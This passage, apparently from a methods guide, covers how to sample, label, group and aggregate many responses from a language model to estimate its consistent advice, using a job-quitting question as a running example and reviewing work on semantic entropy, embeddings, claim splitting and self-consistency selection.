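Raising the temperature mostly changes the phrasing of a model's responses, not their substance. Temperature affects the choice of every token, but only a few tokens in a response determine its advice. At many other points, the most likely candidates are different ways of saying the same thing, such as "wait" and "hold off". A higher temperature makes all these choices more random, so nearly every response is worded differently, but the advice changes only if one of the few decisive tokens changes. *Intent Factored Generation* makes the same claim, citing earlier work by Peeperkorn and colleagues rather than testing it.

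Nicholson's study of run-to-run drift also measured the vocabulary overlap between pairs of responses, where 1 means both use exactly the same words. For gpt-4o-mini, the average overlap between repeats of a prompt was 0.89 at temperature zero and 0.52 at 0.7. Rewording the prompt at temperature zero lowered the overlap less, to 0.63.

Temperature can also change the advice. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the higher-scoring token's probability from 73% to 62%. If those tokens were "Not" and "Yes" at the start of a response, the higher temperature alone would make the model less consistent. A study of what users receive should therefore use the settings users get. Haase and colleagues used each provider's defaults partly for this reason.

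### Stating the intent first

*Intent Factored Generation* tries to vary the content directly. The model first writes a short statement of intent, such as a few keywords or a summary, at a relatively high temperature. It then writes the full response at a lower temperature, with that statement added to the prompt. In the job example, the first step might produce "keep job, save more" or "quit, test demand", and the second step would turn it into advice. Developers can teach a model to do this with a few examples in the prompt or by training it on responses labelled with intents.

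The method does increase variety, which made a set of attempts more useful. On 182 programming problems, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B solved 55 within ten attempts with stated intents and 48 without them. With a single attempt, it solved 30 with stated intents and 34 without, so individual attempts were perhaps slightly worse. On mathematics problems, stating intents also made a correct solution more likely to appear among several attempts.

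Two other experiments measured both variety in meaning and quality. A conversational model trained with intents received a higher score from a reward model, which predicts human preferences, at any given level of variety. For comments on news articles, the method kept the text more coherent than ordinary sampling did at high levels of variety.

The extra variety doesn't all come from the higher temperature, because asking for an intent changes what the model writes even without a hotter first step. When both steps used the same temperature, the method still beat ordinary sampling on the programming problems, though by less than with two temperatures. On mathematics, a single temperature did just as well as two.

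The experiments don't compare stated intents with the content of ordinary answers, so they don't show what the model would have said without being asked for an intent. The nearest check found that generated news comments resembled real readers' comments in traits such as toxicity and coherence, but the models had been trained on those comments, and the check didn't cover whether the generated comments took the same positions. Stated intents and ordinary answers probably differ, because asking for an intent changes the prompt, the examples may favour certain kinds of intent, and a higher temperature gives rare intents a larger share.

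An investigator could test this directly by drawing 100 job responses each way and comparing the shares of "not yet", "yes" and "it depends". Until someone has done that for the model in question, the method is better suited to finding advice the model could give than to estimating how often the model gives it. If a stated intent contains a new kind of advice, the investigator can look for it in a larger set of ordinary responses.

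### Reusing the random noise

Sometimes the aim is to compare two prompts, and chance differences in style get in the way. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, reduce these differences by using the same randomness for both prompts. One way to draw a token is to give every candidate a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and choose the token with the largest value of

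$$\log p_i + g_i$$

This selects each token with its usual probability $p_i$. If the program uses the same random numbers for a second prompt, it will tend to choose the same tokens in both responses.

Suppose a single token decides the advice, and the model outputs "not yet" 65% of the time under one wording and 55% under another, with "yes" as the only alternative. Responses sampled independently under the two wordings would agree 51.5% of the time. If the responses shared the same sampling noise, they would agree 90% of the time, and each wording would still produce "not yet" at its own rate.

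In a longer text, an extra word in one response shifts everything after it, so the same words are no longer matched with the same random numbers. De Mijolla and colleagues solve this by recycling the random numbers. After each token, the program draws a new number for the chosen token and rescales the old numbers for all the others, so a tendency to favour a word carries over to later positions. They prove that each response, taken alone, still follows the model's ordinary probabilities.

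They tested the method on 300 questions and a paraphrase of each. An automatic score for similarity in meaning rose from 71.2 to 80.1 for the base version of Llama 3 and from 85.6 to 87.4 for the version trained to follow instructions. Style also became more consistent. In an experiment with Mistral 7B, the chance that answers to two different coding questions would both begin directly with code, or both not, rose from 0.50 to 0.73. For questions that asked for a list, the chance of a match in terseness rose from 0.50 to 0.64. Lowering the temperature can also make answers more similar, but the temperature had to be roughly halved to achieve the same gain.

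Shared noise helps when the quantity of interest is a difference between two rates. If $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of two paired responses,

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Sharing noise makes the covariance positive in the example, which lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.15 to 0.07 with 20 pairs. In a real response many tokens affect the advice, so the gain would be smaller. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used shared noise to compare different models on the same questions, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The same algebra applies to two prompts for one model, including the opposed framings used to measure sycophancy.

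Shared noise, however, makes an average over wordings less precise, because the covariance adds to the variance. It also inflates the agreement between responses, which would make a model look more consistent than it is. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a related effect when they ranked models by how often one model's answer beat another's. With more than two models, shared and independent noise could produce different rankings even with unlimited samples.

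Repeating a prompt with the same noise returns the same response, so every new pair needs new noise. The method also requires control over the random draws, which in practice limits it to models the investigator can run.

### Sampling across perspectives

*Opinion Fuzzing*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea of varying the prompt. It recommends asking a question in 4 to 20 wordings, of several models, and through simulated personas such as an expert or a sceptic. The investigator then averages the answers and studies which of these choices affect them. The proposal estimates that 400 short calls would cost only $0.11 to $3.80, depending on the model, though newer models have since replaced the ones it priced.

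In the proposal's main example, which is hypothetical, a model forecasts about a 65% chance that American solar capacity will pass 500 gigawatts by 2030. Sampling more widely then produces a 50-point range, and asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 points. The proposal counts this increase as a bias, but "Is it achievable?" and "Will it happen?" are different questions, and a model that gives a higher figure for the first may have interpreted both correctly.

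A study of one model's consistent intent doesn't need the other models. Personas need more care, because a model answering as a sceptic is following an instruction to sound sceptical. Its answers shouldn't be averaged with its ordinary advice, but they can be useful as a separate condition. If the model still answers "not yet" when playing an enthusiastic investor, that advice is hard to change. According to the proposal, personas need empirical testing before they become a core part of the method.

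It also suggests letting a language model design the study, with 50 broad queries followed by 300 aimed at anomalies. Some of the hundreds of combinations of wording and persona will look unusual by chance, so any pattern found this way should be confirmed on new responses.

### What to record

The investigator should record the conditions to which the result applies. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes checking whether a prompt's outputs remain stable when the model is updated, which is possible only if the original study recorded the version. Nicholson reports the dated version of gpt-4o-mini, the months of the experiments, the temperature and other sampling settings, the maximum length and the number of retries. The record should also include the exact prompts, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user may not see) and the reasoning setting.

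The record should also show whether each response came from a new session. When Nicholson fed each answer from gpt-4o-mini into the next prompt at a temperature of 0.7, average vocabulary overlap rose from 0.52 to 0.71. Responses that build on one another can therefore look more consistent than independent ones.

Refusals should be counted separately. Nicholson excluded them, which is reasonable when comparing wording, but a refusal to advise the user is part of the model's behaviour. Suppose one wording of the job question gets ten answers, eight of them "not yet", and another gets eight refusals and two answers, one of them "not yet". "Not yet" makes up 45% of all responses and 75% of the answers. Calculating its share of the answers under each wording and averaging the two gives 65%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports one rate for all responses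 and another for answered ones, and averages the second across prompts so that prompts with more answers don't dominate.

Answers cut off by a length limit also need a label. If the response that begins "What an exciting idea, and you've clearly thought hard about it!" stopped there, a reader would probably count it as a "yes", although the full response tells the user to stay in the job.

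## Reducing each response to its content

Before counting the advice in 20 responses to the job question, an investigator has to record the content of each one without its length, tone or wording. The main methods are labeling the decision in each response, grouping responses that imply one another, comparing numerical representations of the texts, and splitting each response into separate claims. These methods differ in the resources they require and the mistakes they tend to produce.

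### Labelling the decision

A person or a language model reads each response and picks one label from a fixed list, such as "not yet", "yes", "it depends", "refusal" and "other". This takes one judgement per response, and anyone can check a label by rereading the text.

Writing rules for borderline cases takes most of the effort. "Yes, once you have saved a year's expenses" starts with "yes" but means the user should stay in the job for now. If the label records what the user should do now, this response belongs with "not yet". The rule for "I'd probably wait" depends on whether the study is about the direction of the advice or its strength. The investigator should write these rules down before labelling the full set, because otherwise the same phrase may be labelled differently early on and later.

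A common error is to force a response into a label that doesn't fit. "Ask for unpaid leave and test the idea" is neither "yes" nor "not yet", but a coder with no "other" label will probably file it under "not yet". Tone can also mislead a coder, since a response that begins "What an exciting idea" sounds like a "yes". Asking the coder to copy out the sentence that contains the recommendation makes this mistake easier to catch. Labels also discard reasons, so a "not yet" based on thin savings gets the same label as one based on a weak business idea.

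### Grouping responses that entail one another

If the investigator doesn't know in advance what kinds of answer to expect, the categories can come from the responses themselves. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to do this as part of semantic entropy. They treat two texts as having the same meaning if each entails the other, so that a reader could infer either one from the other. The algorithm works as follows:

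1. Put the first response in a group of its own.
2. Take the next response and pair it with the first member of an existing group. Attach the question to both.
3. Give the pair to a natural language inference model, a classifier that labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
4. Swap the two texts and run the classifier again.
5. If both runs return "entailment", add the response to that group. If not, try the next group, and start a new group if none fits.
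6. Repeat until every response has a group.

The question is included because many answers mean little without it. "Paris" alone states nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means "The capital of France is Paris." Comparing each response only with the first member of a group reduces the number of comparisons. If 20 responses fall into three groups, the algorithm checks at most 54 pairs instead of all 190.

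Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups. With $p(c \mid x)$ for the total probability of the responses in group $c$, given the prompt $x$, the formula is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Model providers don't always release the probabilities of responses, so McCabe and colleagues use a version that replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of responses in each group. For the illustrative split of 13, 5 and 2, this gives the 0.86 nats (natural units) calculated earlier. If all 20 responses are worded differently and each counts as a separate answer, every share is 1/20 and the entropy is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats. The difference of 2.14 nats is variation among responses that give the same advice.

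Kuhn's team designed the measure to predict when a model's answer to a factual question is wrong, and tested the grouping step separately. They labelled 300 answers by hand for each of two question sets, and the algorithm's judgements were correct for 92.7% in one set and about 95% in the other. Most of these answers were short. The grouping was less accurate when answers were incoherent. At a temperature of 1.5, many were nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage, and only 61% of 100 sampled judgements were correct.

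### Where entailment goes wrong

Requiring entailment in both directions is too strict for long answers. One of the responses to the job question reads "Not yet. Six months is thin. Save a year's expenses first." Another gives the same advice and adds that the user should work on the business at weekends. The longer response implies the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't imply the advice about weekends, so the algorithm puts them in different groups.

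This can change the result of a vote. Suppose details of this kind split the 13 "not yet" responses into groups of 4, 4, 3 and 2. The entropy doubles, from 0.86 to 1.74, and the 5 "yes" responses become the largest group. A program that reported the largest group would return "yes", even though 13 responses said "not yet".

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured the problem in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, using 1,000 pairs that each contained the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. A typical pair would be "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and when he published it. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.29, although the two responses in each pair gave the same answer. These pairs are an extreme case, which helps explain why Kuhn's team found much higher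 accuracy. However, advice from a current model often runs to several paragraphs, and two responses of that length will nearly always differ in some detail.

Accepting entailment in only one direction would reduce the splitting, but it would also merge responses that should stay separate. "Keep the job and drop the business idea" entails "keep the job", yet many users would consider these different advice. It is better to first reduce each response to one sentence stating what it tells the user to do. This also turns instructions such as "Save a year's expenses first" into statements, which are easier to test for entailment.

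Judgements of sameness also need not be transitive. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should mean the same as C, but a classifier that tolerates small differences can break this rule. Take three invented responses:

- A: "Wait until you have a year of savings."
- B: "Wait a few months, then go."
- C: "Go soon, once a few things are in place."

A classifier might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three responses join its group and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a second group, for an entropy of 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups can depend on the order of comparison, but didn't find this a noticeable problem in practice. That is plausible for short factual answers, but chains like this one are more likely with advice, which comes in degrees. A simple check is to shuffle the responses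 several times and see whether the groups change.

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, removes the dependence on order by comparing every pair of responses. A language model labels each pair as having the same meaning or not. Liu treats these labels as noisy, with the model labeling a pair "same" with probability $p$ if the responses match in meaning and probability $q$ if they don't. The labels form a network, with responses as points and "same" labels as links. Spectral clustering, a standard technique for finding densely linked groups in a network, then sorts the responses into groups. A few wrong labels have little effect, because most of a response's links still point to the right group.

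Liu proves that the resulting entropy converges on the true value as the number of responses grows. The guarantee weakens when the smallest group is very small. It also requires that the number of groups be known or estimated and that errors occur at random. If the judging model regularly mistakes enthusiastic "not yet" responses for "yes", the wrong links will form a pattern that more responses will not remove.

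### Comparison with human labels

McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with a person's judgement. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with more than one acceptable answer, like "Name a continent on Earth". A person removed duplicates and questions with only one possible answer, which left 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the responses by meaning. The table gives the share of response pairs for which each method agreed with the annotator on whether the two responses meant the same thing.

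| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by a small dedicated classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, strict distance limit | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, loose distance limit | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The second column shows how often the methods separated responses with the same meaning. Where the annotator found only one meaning, the dedicated classifier separated 11% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini separated 20%.

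Entailment did best on most measures, but its lead over well-tuned embeddings was small. On one of the two other measures McCabe and colleagues used, embeddings did slightly better for questions with several meanings. Results differed more between distance limits than between the two methods, and someone with no labelled data would not know which limit to choose. Because only one person labelled the responses, the study doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed. The answers were much shorter than typical advice.

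### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it, and its training places texts with related meanings close together. The usual similarity measure for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The network processes each response only once, and the rest is simple arithmetic. In Hoche's experiments, comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds with embeddings and more than a second with entailment.

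Embeddings can rate two texts as similar even when they disagree on the one fact that matters. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact, for example by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The average similarity between the original and altered answers was still 0.91, because the topic, the length and nearly all the words were the same. The same problem arises with "You should leave your job now" and "You shouldn't leave your job now".

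Hoche and colleagues argue that research on semantic uncertainty has focused on the wrong component. Most new methods change how to combine the comparisons between answers, but still use similarity measures from models built for other purposes. The researchers believe the task requires a measure of factual equivalence, which is whether two texts give the same answer to the question.

To build one, they sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 factual questions and had another model mark each answer right or wrong against a reference. Two right answers to the same question should be equivalent, while a right answer and a wrong one should not. The 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one became training data. For a right answer $a$, a second right answer $r$ and a wrong answer $w$, training minimises

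$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{sim}(a, w) - \text{sim}(a, r) + 0.2\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero once the two right answers are at least 0.2 more similar to each other than a right answer is to a wrong one. The network reads the question along with each answer. Because the wrong answers respond to the same question as the right ones, the network can't distinguish them by topic and has to rely on the answer itself.

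After training, the average similarity of the contradictory pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The short and long versions of the same answer scored 0.80, compared with 0.29 under entailment. When Hoche and colleagues used the new measure in existing methods for predicting wrong answers, performance improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 76% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the best existing method.

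The 126 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same trained network and the same 18 combinations of model and question set. They also test the grouping only indirectly, through how well it predicts errors. The similarity scores for individual pairs are more direct evidence. Contradictory pairs averaged 0.45, and the main experiments grouped answers whose similarity exceeded 0.5, which suggests that many contradictory answers would still be grouped together. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved the results.

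All the tests used factual questions, some about images. The training method uses right answers to define its pairs, so it doesn't transfer directly to the job question, which has no right answer. An investigator could instead train on pairs of responses that people have labelled as giving the same or different advice. Even without training, the argument is a reason to compare responses on a specific question, such as whether the user should leave the job now, rather than on overall resemblance.

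### How much style a text carries

Embeddings can also pick up style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) further trained an embedding model to identify which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a text, using 10,000 responses from each. It was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

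Sun and colleagues tested whether instructions could remove these differences, using four smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Without special instructions, the classifier identified the source model 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. So prompting for a set length or format leaves most of the identifying signal in place.

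Much of that signal lies in word choice. For the five chat models, the classifier still reached 88.9% on responses with punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled. It reached 73.1% from formatting alone, with every word replaced by a placeholder.

After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the five chat models' responses, a classifier still identified the source model with 91.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after the responses were reduced to one-paragraph summaries. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in what their responses mean. That is probably part of the explanation, but a paraphrase or translation can also preserve the original's order of points, amount of detail and length, so accuracy after rewriting doesn't measure meaning alone.

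The classifier's success shows that the text contains plenty of style for an embedding to capture. It doesn't prove that style dominates the distances between ordinary embeddings, because the classifier learned each model's habits from thousands of examples. Responses from a single model share many habits, which raise the similarity of every pair. But features that vary between responses, such as length and warmth, are a greater danger to a study of one model.

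An investigator can use a few labelled responses to test whether an embedding sorts them by style. The investigator calculates the average similarity between responses that give the same advice in different styles, then between responses that give different advice in the same style. If the second average is higher, the embedding is sorting by style. In the job example, it would place the blunt "not yet" nearer to the blunt "yes" than to the enthusiastic "not yet". Embedding a one-sentence summary of the advice should help, though the result for summaries suggests that some traces of the original response may remain.

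### Splitting long answers into claims

Two long answers may agree on some pieces of advice, reasons or conditions and conflict on others. Claim splitting therefore breaks each response into short statements and checks each statement separately.

RELIC is an interactive system that does this for people who want to know which parts of a model's answer to trust. Before building it, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people check facts by generating several answers to the same prompt. None generated more than five answers per question, and one said they would inspect only three, picked at random, even if given ten.

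RELIC breaks one response into individual claims. A natural language inference model checks how far the other responses support each claim. The system also turns each claim into a question and finds the answer in each of the other responses. For "Rodrigo is a footballer", the question is "What is Rodrigo's profession?", and the answer in another response might be "actor". The user sees the alternative answers and can open the sentences that support each one.

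Applied to the enthusiastic response in the job example, the method would produce claims such as these:

- The user should stay in the job for now.
- The user should work on the business at weekends.

The first becomes "Should the user leave the job now?" Two of the other three responses answer "no" and one answers "yes". The second becomes "What should the user do about the business in the meantime?" None of the other responses answers it, so they neither support nor contradict the weekend advice. In Cheng's preliminary study, one participant rejected claims that appeared in few responses, while another rejected only those that some response contradicted. A study of consistent intent should record whether each response supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

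Ten people later tried RELIC on answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and Cheng and colleagues report that it helped them judge how reliable the answers were. This was a small test of the tool's usefulness and didn't measure how accurately a program splits advice into claims.

Splitting can easily lose conditions. "Quit if your partner's salary covers the rent" may become "quit", which reverses the advice for a user without a partner. The generated question can also assume too much. For example, "How long should the user wait?" has no sensible answer if the response says to leave today.

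An investigator who splits only one response into claims will miss any claim found only in the others. Splitting only the enthusiastic response, for example, would miss "You can always get another job." Splitting every response avoids this but takes much more work. Twenty responses with four claims each yield 80 claims, and checking each claim against the other 19 responses takes 1,520 comparisons. Many of the claims will also be duplicates that the investigator has to merge.

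### Choosing a method and checking it

Labelling is usually the best choice for a question with a clear decision, such as whether to leave a job. If the possible answers are unknown, entailment grouping or embeddings can sort a first batch of responses, which someone then reads to draw up a list of labels. Claim splitting is worth the extra work when the reasons and conditions matter, or when no single decision captures the answer. Embeddings alone work poorly for counting advice, but they are useful for finding unusual responses among thousands.

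Whatever the method, the investigator should compare its output with labels assigned by hand. Two people should label the same responses without seeing the program's labels or each other's. How often they agree shows how clear the categories are, and unclear categories limit how accurate the program can be. A second language model is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

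Raw agreement can be flattering when one label is common. If 65% of responses say "not yet", a program that gives every response that label will be right 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who each use the three labels at rates of 65%, 25% and 10% would agree by chance 49.5% of the time ($0.65^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.10^2$). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.80. With 100 hand-labelled responses, an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

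Rare answers need a separate check. Suppose the true rate of "yes" is 5%, and the program finds 90% of the "yes" responses but also mislabels 5% of the others as "yes". It will report a rate of

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 9.3\%$$

which is nearly double the true figure, and more than half of the responses it labels "yes" will be mistakes. The investigator should therefore read every response with a rare label, as well as a random sample of the rest to look for cases the program missed. If there are too many to read, the hand labels can correct the total. With $r$ for the reported share, $h$ for the proportion of true cases the program finds and $f$ for the proportion of other responses it mislabels, the true share is $(r - f)/(h - f)$.

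The hand-labelled responses should also include a range of lengths and tones, so that the investigator can compare the program's error rates across them. If the program mislabels 20% of the enthusiastic "not yet" responses as "yes" but none of the plain ones, the model will seem to recommend quitting more often when its tone is enthusiastic, even if its advice never changes.

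## Combining the samples into one account

After labelling the advice in 20 responses, or splitting the responses into claims, an investigator still needs a rule for combining the results into one account. Some rules return a label, some select one of the original responses, and others produce a new response.

The studies behind these rules measured answer quality, such as whether the mathematics was right or the code worked. They did not measure whether a rule recovers consistent intent, so a high score is evidence about intent only to the extent that a model's good answers are also its usual ones.

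### Majority vote

A majority vote returns the most common label, which is "not yet" for the illustrative split of 13, 5 and 2. The winner needs more votes than any other label but not more than half, so in a split of 8, 7 and 5 a label wins with 40%. Because a label has no length or tone, style can affect the result only through labelling mistakes.

Some versions give more weight to confident responses. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible next token. If all tokens were about equally likely, the model was close to guessing. Their score, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities were from that state, averaged over the whole response. They rank the $N$ responses by this score, and the response with rank $r$ casts

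$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its answer. With $p = 0$ this is an ordinary vote, and as $p$ grows, the most confident response comes to decide the result alone. On mathematics problems with clear answers, Kang and colleagues found that simply taking the most confident response was less accurate than an ordinary vote, but that the combination beat both.

Weighting by confidence doesn't suit a study of consistent intent, which concerns how often a model gives each kind of advice. Suppose the model advises "wait" in four of five responses and "leave now" in the fifth, which has the highest confidence. With $p = 3$, the fifth response gets $5^3 = 125$ votes and the other four get $64 + 27 + 8 + 1 = 100$ in total. The rule then returns "leave now", which the model advised in only one of the five responses.

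### Choosing the most typical response

If the responses are too varied for a fixed list of labels, a rule can return the one that most resembles the rest. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which takes its name from statistical decision theory, does this directly. Given responses $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ and a similarity measure $u$, it returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u\bigl(y, y^{(j)}\bigr)$$

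The rule uses a measure $u$ to compare each response with all the others, averages the scores and picks the response with the highest average. If $u$ is 1 when two responses have the same label and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of responses with that label, so the rule picks a response with the most common label, as a majority vote would. With any other measure, the result depends on what that measure scores highly.

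Five invented responses to the job question, labelled A to E, contain seven different claims between them. Claims 1 to 3 are "wait", "save more" and "test the business part-time". Claims 4 to 6 are incidental advice, such as "find a mentor", and claim 7 is "leave now". One way to measure similarity is overlap, the number of claims two responses share divided by the number that appear in either. A and B share two claims out of three, so their overlap is 0.67. A's overlap is 0.50 with C, 0.67 with D and 0 with E, so its average overlap with the other four responses is 0.46.

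| Response | Claims | Average overlap with the other four | Average share of each other response's claims that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| D | 1, 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Average overlap selects A, which is sensible because A contains exactly the claims that appear in more than half of the responses. The last column instead measures only how much of each other response the candidate covers. This measure selects C because a long response covers more and the measure doesn't penalize extra claims.

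In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), Wu, Fernandes and colleagues compared several similarity measures on five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all now old. They drew 30 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.3. One measure was Prometheus 2, a small language model trained to grade answers, which scored each response from 1 to 5 using another response as the reference answer. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied prompts. A judge model compares the chosen response to each prompt with GPT-4's, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length.

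Selection with Prometheus raised the average score by 3.6 points compared with always taking the most probable token. Two measures that compare the responses word by word raised it by 1.3 and 1.5 points, while an embedding model lowered it by 1.4. Not all embedding models lower the score, since another raised it by 1.6 points on the two Llama 2 models that Wu and colleagues tried it on. They suspect that embedding models miss fine differences between similar texts.

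The 3.6-point gain is weak evidence about typicality, because a grading model has its own standards for a good answer. When Prometheus graded each response without a reference, picking the highest-graded response still gained 1.7 points. Part of the 3.6-point gain may therefore come from the grader's standards rather than from agreement among the responses. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 30 responses require 870 gradings.

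### Finding the centre of the largest group

Embedding-Based Agreement looks for the largest group of similar responses before it picks one. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute an embedding of each response.
2. Start with every response in its own group, and repeatedly join the two most similar groups.
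3. Of all the groupings this produces, keep the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when responses are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.
4. Average the embeddings in the largest group to find its centre, and return the response nearest to it.

Ontalvilla and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from each of several models and applied the rule to random subsets of up to 256. They report that the rule beat random choice by up to 17 points in mathematics, up to 4 in code and about 1 point in summaries. The summary score was Rouge-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

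The gain in mathematics depends heavily on which text goes into the embedding. The following table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 256 responses per problem.

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.8% |
| Embedding-Based Agreement, whole responses | 63.9% |
| Embedding-Based Agreement, final answers only | 69.2% |
| Majority vote on final answers | 71.9% |

The gain for this model was close to 17 points when the program embedded only the final answers, but about 11 points when it embedded whole responses. Ontalvilla and colleagues explain that embeddings also reflect word choice and the structure of the reasoning, so two responses that reach the same answer can have different embeddings. This is another reason to embed a one-sentence summary of the advice instead of the whole response.

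It is unclear whether the grouping step matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, picking the response nearest the centre of all the embeddings, without grouping, also scored 63.9%, while picking the farthest scored 30.0%. Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that grouping adds little. But for Qwen3 8B, the method scored 89.9% with grouping and 85.3% without it, barely above the 84.5% for random choice.

### Training the comparison

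Latent Self-Consistency gives each response a vector suited to this comparison. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) add six artificial tokens to the end of each response and average the model's internal values for those tokens to get the vector. They trained only the six tokens, on examples where responses with the same final answer should get similar vectors and responses with different answers should not.

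With $S_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between the vectors of responses $i$ and $j$, each response gets the score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

and the rule returns the response with the highest score. Because of the exponential, a few close matches count for more than many loose ones. A variant estimates the size of the largest group and averages only over that many neighbours. Both versions add less than 1% to the running time, but they require access to the model's internal values, so they don't work with models available only through a company's servers.

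Oh and Lee also came closer to measuring consistent intent by drawing ten responses to each question and checking whether the chosen response belonged to the largest group of agreeing responses. Across seven sets of questions, Latent Self-Consistency chose from the largest group 93% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 75% for random choice. This is the most relevant result among these studies, although it covers only one prompt per question and relies on GPT-4.1's judgement to identify the largest group for long answers.

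Their results also show that methods with similar quality scores can differ in how often they choose a typical response. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Latent Self-Consistency and an alternative method, Universal Self-Consistency, chose true answers about equally often, at 43.5% and 44.2%. But Universal Self-Consistency chose a response from outside the largest group 19% of the time, compared with 7% for Latent Self-Consistency.

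### Asking the model to choose

In Universal Self-Consistency, the investigator puts all the responses into a single prompt and asks a language model to select the most consistent one, based on majority consensus. The method returns that response unchanged. It needs no labels, embeddings or formula, and it can work even when no two answers match exactly. For instance, if each response is a different list of names, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others.

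With eight responses, this works about as well as a majority vote. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) tested it with Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for a majority vote and 82.9% for random choice. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are free text and can't be counted as votes, it chose truthful answers 67.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for random choice.

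A model may choose less accurately when it has more responses to choose from. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from 8 to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and the model's choices matched the majority vote less often. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 70.0% with 8 responses to 67.5% with 128, which was still above the 66.0% for random choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because models have trouble with long prompts and with counting.

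The order of the responses can matter too. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, gave the model as many of 50 responses as would fit in the prompt, and it picked the first one most of the time. Chen and colleagues had shuffled their eight responses five times and seen almost no change in accuracy, so their model wasn't simply taking the first response, which would have lowered its accuracy to the level of random choice. But accuracy can stay the same even when each shuffle leads to a different choice. For the job question, an investigator should shuffle the responses several times and check whether the model picks the same advice each time.

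Small changes to the instruction also affect the result. When Chen and colleagues asked for the "most detailed" summary instead of the "most consistent" one, the Rouge-1 score on a set of government reports rose from 40.2 to 42.4. That helps someone who wants a good summary, but the most detailed of eight summaries is unlikely to be typical.

### Merging recurrent claims

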